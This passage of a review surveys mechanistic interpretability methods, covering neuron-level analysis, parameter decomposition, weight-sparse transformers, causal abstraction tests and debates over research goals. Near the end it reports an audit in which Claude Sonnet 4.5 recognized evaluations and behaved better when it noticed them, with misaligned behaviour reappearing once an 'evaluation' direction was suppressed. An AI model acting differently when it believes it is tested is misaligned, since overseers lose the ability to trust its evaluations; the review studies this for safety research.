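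In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. So the model spreads a fact across many neurons, but one can still interpret those neurons.

The "John" neuron helps the top-down approach because a single label describes its effect. It helps the bottom-up approach less, because a rule for when the neuron activates would still have to mention both password crackers and Gospels, and perhaps many other Johns.

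Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons chosen by their examples, descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. Smith and colleagues similarly found that trained probes outperform SAEs when the researcher already knows the target. The neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did, although using them requires no additional training.

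One can accept all this and still believe in superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. There is more need for it in the stream. For example, in a model with a 768-dimensional stream and four layers of 3,072 neurons, 12,288 neurons share those 768 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

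If this is right, the connections between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves, because some of those connections will be interference weights. Unlike Linsefors, Turner and colleagues consider neurons polysemantic, but they expect interference in the connections even between perfect features.

### Splitting the weights

Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, so something else has to serve as their parts. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will win. Balsam thinks MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, while attention will need parameter decomposition.

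An SAE splits up the activations, whereas parameter decomposition splits up the weights that produce them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the parts. They must add up to the network's original weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this into a method called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition, and were the first to apply such a method to a whole language model. VPD writes each weight matrix as

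$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activations $x$ lie along the direction $v_c$, and outputs the direction $u_c$ multiplied by that amount. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down, but the model must still give nearly the same output when

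$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

replaces the original matrix (leaving out the remainder). A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between without affecting the output.

The output must stay the same under every allowed combination, not only when all the unimportant subcomponents are off. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a weaker test might classify both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so VPD must classify both as important.

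The same requirement prevents a decomposition from becoming a lookup table. Such a table would have a separate part for every training text, and each part would reproduce the right output when it was the only one switched on. These parts would explain nothing about the network. They would also fail the test under VPD, because all the other parts could be on at the same time and obscure the right part's output.

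There are too many combinations to check them all, so the training samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones. The earlier method used only random combinations. The training also penalizes subcomponents for being important too often, which favors separating jobs that a single subcomponent could otherwise combine.

### What VPD found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, then used VPD to split its 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were in use at the end, and on average 205 of these mattered at each token position. They also tried allowing from half to four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed about the same, whereas the number of transcoder features in use kept rising as the dictionaries grew. So VPD seems to avoid one of the main problems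 with SAEs, which is that the researcher's choice of size determines the parts.

Linsefors, who worked on VPD, uses the number of subcomponents in use as another argument against superposition in neurons. There are fewer of them than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even counting those for attention. If the MLP layers used superposition, one would expect more mechanisms than neurons. The argument depends on VPD having found nearly all the mechanisms, and the reconstruction results suggest that it may not have.

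| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it predicted equally badly. With only the important subcomponents, the model does about as well as it did 11% of the way through training. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had a similar score, 10%, but it replaced the activations at only one place, while VPD covers every layer. The comparison is loose because the last stretch of training may improve GPT-4 more or less than it improves a model this small.

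The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and altered output probabilities, which is 0 when they are the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the output. The researchers don't think complete resistance is desirable, since an extensive search can exploit random interference in parts the model isn't using. They aren't sure how much resistance is enough.

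VPD is most useful for attention. Researchers have usually treated each head as a unit, but VPD's subcomponents can extend across several heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on almost every token, and together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

Another pair works much like the "If … then" rule. One subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" at the current position, and the other responds to an earlier "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is". As one would expect from a simple rule, they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The rule comes from two pieces of the network's own weights, without a dictionary of features. But the meanings of the pieces still come from example texts, because even in the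 second layer the subcomponents don't read tokens directly.

### Six parts or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues built an attribution graph of the subcomponents responsible. In one version, they kept the smallest set that could produce "her" with everything else turned off. The six subcomponents in this set formed two easily understood paths. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

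That result would normally count as a success, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents partly back on. The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the other words that the rest of the network would promote. When the researchers also required the graph to withstand an adversary, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the adversary lowered the probability only to 0.443. They explained the two main paths and didn't try to understand the rest.

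The small graph correctly describes a way the model could produce "her", but it is a poor description of how the model actually does so. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers usually find circuits by keeping whatever is sufficient to produce the behavior. We can't conclude that the true number is 150, because that figure depends on how hard the adversary searches. Still, the increase from six to 150 shows how much a readable graph can leave out.

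The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction to promote "o", which turns ":" into a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more across text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so this was a favorable case for the hand edit.

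Some subcomponents are less specialized. One in the "princess" graph is active on female names but also in other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the method would probably struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The graphs also show how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so one can't run a graph in place of the model.

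### Training a network to have fewer connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

In a sparse model, most weights are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This may also make those dimensions individually meaningful. An ordinary transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, but rotating a sparse model's stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Sparsity therefore encourages the model to use particular dimensions, which the researchers call channels.

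The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuit for quotation marks has five residual channels, two MLP neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel in an attention head. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

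For this small task, the network's own neurons and weights serve as parts for both approaches, and one can follow every connection from the tokens to the answer. Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging over the earlier tokens to estimate the depth. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes, and they confirmed this. Correctly predicting a mistake is better evidence for an explanation of a circuit than finding that the circuit looks sensible.

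The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware is poor at skipping zeros. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

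They also confirmed that removing a circuit's parts ruins the task, which shows that the parts are necessary but not that the rest of the model does nothing. Their search held the unused parts at fixed values, similar to the search that found only six subcomponents for "princess". An adversarial test might well show that the quotation-mark circuit is larger than it appears.

A sparse model can't directly explain an existing dense one, since the two may work differently. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges" to a dense model. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates dense activations $h$ into sparse ones, and another translates sparse activations $s$ back:

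$$\hat{s} = \text{AbsTopK}(E h), \qquad \hat{h} = D s$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices (I leave out the offsets), and AbsTopK keeps the few entries furthest from zero. Training rewards accurate translations. It also runs part of the computation on each input in one model and the rest in the other, and requires the final predictions to match the dense model's.

Someone can then change a readable channel in the sparse model, translate the change and add it to the dense model. When the researchers did this with the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's prediction shifted toward the other mark.

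A working bridge requires more than matching outputs. Networks A and B both compute exclusive-or, but no bridge between their hidden layers could work in either direction. Network A has the same activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which B distinguishes, and B has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which A distinguishes. However, $E$ and $D$ are also learned, like an SAE's encoder and decoder, so the researcher is again studying the network through a second trained model. Gao and colleagues tested bridges only on small models and a few of the simple tasks, and they call the results preliminary.

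## How can we test whether two explanations agree?

Comparing two explanations of one network requires translating between their terms, much as a bridge translates one network's activations into another's. Suppose someone working from the inputs says that a network counts how many of its two inputs are on and subtracts 2 if both are, while someone working from the inside has a list of labelled neurons. The two explanations agree if each quantity in the first has a part of the network that holds it, and if changing that part changes the output as the first explanation predicts.

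We can't test whether two explanations agree by comparing outputs, since networks A and B always give the same outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the model's outputs. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The interactions of exclusive-or are behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to A.

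### Swapping part of one run into another

The usual way to test for a match inside the network comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we guess that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, and that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeat the first run with that group's activations copied from the second. If the guess is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention.

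A probe might find the sum of the first two numbers in neurons that no later layer uses. Copying those neurons would leave the output at 6, so the swap would expose the mistake.

Causal abstraction is the relation that such swaps test. An alignment gives each variable in the proposed algorithm $H$ its own set of activations in the network $L$, and a map $\tau$ translates the activations into values of the variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

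$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets the activations $I$ to the values $i$. In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Giving each variable its own activations matters too. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without the agreement showing where each variable is.

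Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, and parts of it behaved like the steps of a logical algorithm for the task. An older type of model was right 46% of the time and had no such parts.

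### Swaps in networks A and B

In network A, $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are on, $h_2$ is 1 only if both are on, and the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. Running it on (1, 0) gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If we then replace $h_2$ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 1, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The explanation "count minus twice AND" predicts this output, because the count is still 1 and AND is now true. Someone who knew only the network's input–output table would have no reason to expect it, because network A never outputs −1 on an ordinary input.

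The same account fails for network B, whatever part of its hidden layer we choose. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give the hidden activations (0, 0), so copying any part of the hidden layer from a run on (1, 1) has the same effect as copying it from a run on (0, 0). But the account predicts that copying AND into a run on (1, 0) gives −1 if it comes from (1, 1) and 1 if it comes from (0, 0). One of these predictions must be wrong. Using combinations of neurons doesn't help, because any function of the hidden activations has the same value for both inputs.

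Network B does pass if we instead explain it as "first input without the second, plus second input without the first". If we copy $h_2$ from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0), this explanation predicts an output of 2, which is what the network gives. So a single swap can distinguish the two networks.

### Searching in rotated directions

In these networks, each variable has a neuron to itself. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, and swapping whole neurons can then reject a correct account. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND:

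$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second. We run the network on (0, 1) and copy $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1). If the guess is right, both inputs should now count as 1 and the answer should be "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 and $h_2$ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false".

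The guess was nearly right. The weights just rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If we swap the first of these coordinates and then undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. Each swap now has the form

$$h' = R^\top\big(m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

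where $R$ is the rotation and $R^\top$ reverses it. The list $m$ has a 1 for each rotated coordinate that should hold the variable and a 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The network's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $R$, until the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. This makes DAS a top-down method with a known target, like a probe, except that it learns from what the activations do and not from what they correlate with.

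The researcher has to decide in advance how many coordinates to assign to each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead made this choice part of training, so that the search could work on Alpaca, a full-sized language model.

In one of the original tests, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output whether both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found separate directions for "the first two match" and "the last two match", with an IIA of 100%. In another test, a language model had to classify whether a sentence followed from one that differed by a single word. DAS found a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with an IIA of 100%. But this implication variable could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, while the matching variables could not be split into the separate items.

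So in the second case the directions held both words, which is enough information to work out whether one implies the other, and later layers may have done the comparison. A perfect score shows that a location holds enough information to determine a variable, but not that the network has already computed the variable there, which we would need to know for a bottom-up account.

### How many explanations pass?

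Two different accounts can also correctly predict the results of the same swaps. Suppose we read network A's output as "yes" if it is above one half and "no" otherwise. Swaps can produce six combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and both "count minus twice AND" and "at least one is on, and not both" predict the right answer for all six. In the first account $h_1$ is a count, and in the second it is a yes-or-no variable. We can distinguish the accounts only by the exact outputs, such as −1 or 2, and researchers discard that kind of information when they score a language model by its most likely next word.

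Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search completely. In their main example, the network computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, which makes 45,543 interpretations in all.

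Next they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would have an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

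These counts make the disagreement look bigger than it is. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, and so do two placements of the same algorithm, though a reader might not care about either difference. The circuit test is also weak, because it deletes everything outside the circuit. The six subcomponents that could produce "her" after "The princess lost" passed a similar test but failed once an adversary could turn the other subcomponents partly back on. Many of the 85 circuits might fail that way too.

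Still, some of the explanations that passed describe different algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest still left more than one. They suggest stricter tests, in which anyone who leaves a part out of an explanation must show that the part plays no causal role. They accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think that someone would have to show why the problem should go away. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network does have one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. Such an explanation could exist even though the usual tests can't identify it.

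### Maps that are too flexible

DAS considers only rotations, but networks may store some variables in more complicated ways. Allowing more flexible maps can make the test uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible map, then under a few conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, so a fit doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm's variables.

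If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute any intermediate value in the algorithm, and give that value its own coordinate. After a swap, the map only has to return some activations that produce the predicted output. The map then performs all the computation that the algorithm describes.

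Network B isn't a counterexample because it breaks the first condition, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same activations. That collision is also why one swap could refute an account of the network for every possible map. Sutter and colleagues show that, apart from rounding, randomly initialized transformers almost never have such collisions, so refutations this general will seldom be possible in real models.

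Their experiments used reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of items, rotations worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network was no longer using those variables there. With the flexible maps, this difference disappeared, and even networks with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%.

The results for language models were more extreme. In sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. It fitted randomly initialized Pythia models with an IIA of 100%, although those models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gets the task right.

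One algorithm for the pairs task didn't fit in practice, with an IIA of around 50% for every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough to find a fit that exists in theory.

### Restricting the map and testing on new data

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued earlier that saying an object runs a program means very little if any mapping from the object's physical states to the program's states is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept that, with no limits on the map, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, but they deny that all such claims are explanatory.

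One of their examples shows an uninformative match. A circuit receives two pairs of items and computes whether the first pair matches. A separate step reads all four items and computes the final answer, which is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit never compares the second pair by itself, but the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches. A map that computes the second result this way turns the circuit into one that compares each pair and then compares the results. Setting the result of the second comparison in the original circuit requires replacing whole functions, not just changing a value.

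They propose testing what an explanation predicts about new cases. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces in the original test. An algorithm that fits only the examples used to find it gives no reason to expect this success. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

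The results of Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. A rotation fitted the 410-million-parameter Pythia model increasingly well as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map fitted equally well throughout training. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may add something the model lacks.

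*Parasite Features* (2026) shows more directly that linear maps may not be safe, because they can connect unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable someone is looking for. With a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the map makes false matches harder to find, and testing on new data catches some that remain. Neither guarantees that a match is real, and a restricted map could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way.

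### Comparing models without explaining them

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to test whether two networks share an explanation than to identify that explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so researchers produce a sample. They take one of the two models and alter parts that play no role in the task, creating a variant that should still work the same way. Then they check whether the original model's activations are closer to the variant's or to the other model's. Activations are close if linear regression can predict one set from the other. They repeat this many times, starting from each model in turn. If the two models share an explanation, the other model should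 be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They first tested the score on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The score also picked up rough similarities between different algorithms. Four of the six sorted the list and two counted, and the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

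They then tested real models on completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models had up to 2.8 billion parameters. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

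But models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The comparison can't rule this out, because it includes no two models from the same family that are known to work differently. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for unclear reasons. And although the method avoids labelling, someone must still find the circuit first to know which parts are safe to alter.

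They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. This is a first step toward breaking next-token prediction into simpler tasks, but it is far from an explanation of either task.

In principle, someone could use the method to compare a bottom-up account with a trained network by turning the account into a working model, as Sun and Toneva did with their six algorithms, and scoring it against the network. Sun and Toneva haven't tried this with a language model, where writing out the account would be the hard part.

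### When structure and behaviour lead to the same explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to explain a part of a model. One can label the part based on how it is connected to other parts, or observe what it computes when the model runs and describe that. The paper requires both routes to end at the same explanation. Mathematicians draw this as a diagram of arrows and say that the diagram commutes, meaning that every path between the same two points gives the same result.

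A part's label may have nothing to do with what the part does if the label is based only on the wiring. Two models that work differently can also get the same explanation if we look only at behaviour, as networks A and B do from their interactions.

The main example is a small model that identifies an animal and its color. It takes 64 numbers and gives four scores, two for animals and two for colors. In the original wiring, the first 32 numbers go into a shared part that feeds both the animal scores and the color scores, and the other 32 go directly to the color scores. The model has learned to do the two jobs separately, but the wiring suggests that the shared part helps to identify the color. An explanation based on the wiring therefore disagrees with one based on the model's behavior. Removing the connection from the shared part to the color scores leaves the behavior unchanged and makes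 the two explanations agree.

A label such as "a mathematical function" would satisfy the diagram for any part, so Gauderis and colleagues add a second requirement. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part computes, to within a chosen error. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. As a measure of length that a computer can calculate, they add up the bits needed to describe the wiring and the parts:

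$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part})$$

| Version of the model | Boxes and wires | Numbers inside the parts | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided part | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Original wiring | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Unneeded connection removed | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The lengths assume 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 for each number. The last version is shorter than the original wiring whatever bit counts we assume, since it has fewer of both. But if each box or wire took 80 bits, the undivided version would be the shortest of the three, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the last version. The undivided version explains nothing, so the assumed bit counts can determine whether the method favors an explanation at all.

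The formula also leaves out how hard each part is to put into human terms, so a shorter description could consist of parts that nobody can name. Gauderis and colleagues assume that people can understand most of the regularities a model uses, and they show that shortening the description improves the explanation if each part is weighted by how hard it is to understand. Nobody yet knows how to set such weights for a language model.

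Their framework shows how closely existing methods have to match the original network. A transcoder has to match the layer it replaces, whereas an attribution graph, in their classification, has to match only the model's overall behaviour, so its nodes needn't correspond to individual components of the model. They see their method as a way to generate candidate algorithms that DAS could test. So far they have worked through only the animal-and-color model, and haven't applied the method to a trained network of any size.

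## Is a complete connection worth pursuing?

Nobody has traced every internal feature of a large language model back to the tokens that produce it, and researchers disagree about whether to try. Some doubt that it is possible, and others that the result would explain what people most want to know.

### Different levels of explanation

Zou and colleagues argue that a representation, such as a direction for honesty, deserves study at its own level, even if nobody has yet explained the neurons and circuits beneath it. They think reducing it to small parts can hide what matters. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses birds to make a similar point. Birds in a flock steer toward the average heading of their neighbors, and nobody could discover that rule by studying a single bird.

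The comparison is a bit unfair to people who study small parts of networks, because they can record every neuron at once. But a complete record isn't an explanation. Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, and He et al. point out that the map alone wasn't enough to explain the worm's behavior.

He and colleagues recommend using a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr rather than explaining networks only at the top level. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. They illustrate the levels with a cash register and also apply them to deception by AI models. Network A, the small exclusive-or network, can be explained at the same three levels.

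| Level | What one asks | Cash register | Network A | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It adds | Exclusive-or | What counts as lying, and what makes the model do it? |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | Add the last digits first and carry | Count the inputs that are on, then subtract 2 if both are | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do they combine? |
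| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or a chip | Two neurons and their weights | Which layers, heads and neurons are involved? |

Networks A and B are identical at the computational level but differ at the other two levels. Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so they describe the computational level, whereas an SAE feature is supposed to be a piece of the algorithm. The two strategies are therefore hard to match partly because they describe different levels.

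He et al. think that most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. This seems like a problem for studying deception, because a researcher who hasn't settled what counts as lying can't tell whether a "deception" feature is the right one.

### What neuroscientists learned

Each level also limits what can be true at the others. The task rules out many algorithms, and the hardware rules out more. For example, a feature that reads two numbers directly can't detect "the sum is 5", so a model that adds needs an intermediate step. Someone who works both top-down and bottom-up can use both limits.

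Vilas and colleagues give the example of speech research, where neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits affect speech processing but made progress on what each part does only after someone proposed the steps the task requires. Vilas and colleagues think many interpretability studies stop too early, after finding a component that affects a behavior but before working out what operation it performs. For example, finding the layers of a GPT model that carry a fact doesn't guarantee that changing those layers will edit the fact properly.

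Vilas and colleagues also warn against expecting enough detail to produce an explanation. Supporters of large brain-mapping efforts, such as the Human Connectome Project, hoped that detailed maps would lead to explanations of mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues agree with critics that this mostly didn't happen, partly because brain circuits and mental functions rarely match one to one.

Networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers have the exact weights and can repeat any experiment. This removes some of the obstacles that brain mappers faced, but not the matching problem. Méloux and colleagues knew everything about their tiny networks and still found thousands of interpretations that passed their tests.

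Vilas and colleagues suggest choosing parts by how well they fit the steps of a plausible algorithm. One proposed step in speech recognition is to cut the stream of sound into segments. To learn how the brain does this, neuroscientists found it useful to ignore the wiring of individual circuits and study the rhythms of whole groups of neurons. If neural networks are similar, neurons may be the right parts for one question and multidimensional subspaces for another, and there may be no single dictionary that suits every question.

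### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defends the most demanding goal, that of fully understanding how neural networks work. One of Gao's main reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A programmer who can read the source code has a similar advantage over one who can only run the program and guess.

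Gao's evidence that this is feasible comes mostly from the sparse models. A person can often fully understand one of their circuits for a simple task in a day. Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the whole model are far less interpretable than those in the isolated circuits. Gao also acknowledges that the circuits haven't passed full causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations throughout a model with others that the explanation treats as equivalent.

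Gao thinks researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1 if they designed good measures of interpretability and optimized for them. GPT-1 is from 2018, so even if this succeeded, researchers would still be very far from making today's models interpretable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* likewise calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

People who hold this view can still expect to reach higher levels of explanation by working up from the small parts. An essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that early work on image models uncovered many large-scale patterns once researchers understood the small parts. It attributes the lack of similar findings in language models to superposition. If Cammarata is right that superposition was largely a misdiagnosis, that obstacle is smaller than it looked.

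Cammarata's essay has attracted attention outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest may indicate where funding will go, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

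### Judging methods by what they can do

By contrast, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change on 1 December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The team doesn't claim that work on complete reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and investment.

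Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in tests had dropped to 0%, which looked too good to be true. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for "this is an evaluation" and subtracted it from the activations. When they ran the tests again, the rate was about 8%. The researchers needed a direction for one known concept, but they didn't need to know how the model computed that concept from the prompt.

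Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a proxy task for each project, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress toward safety. They then recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

This advice comes partly from regret about SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests, even though the results were disappointing.

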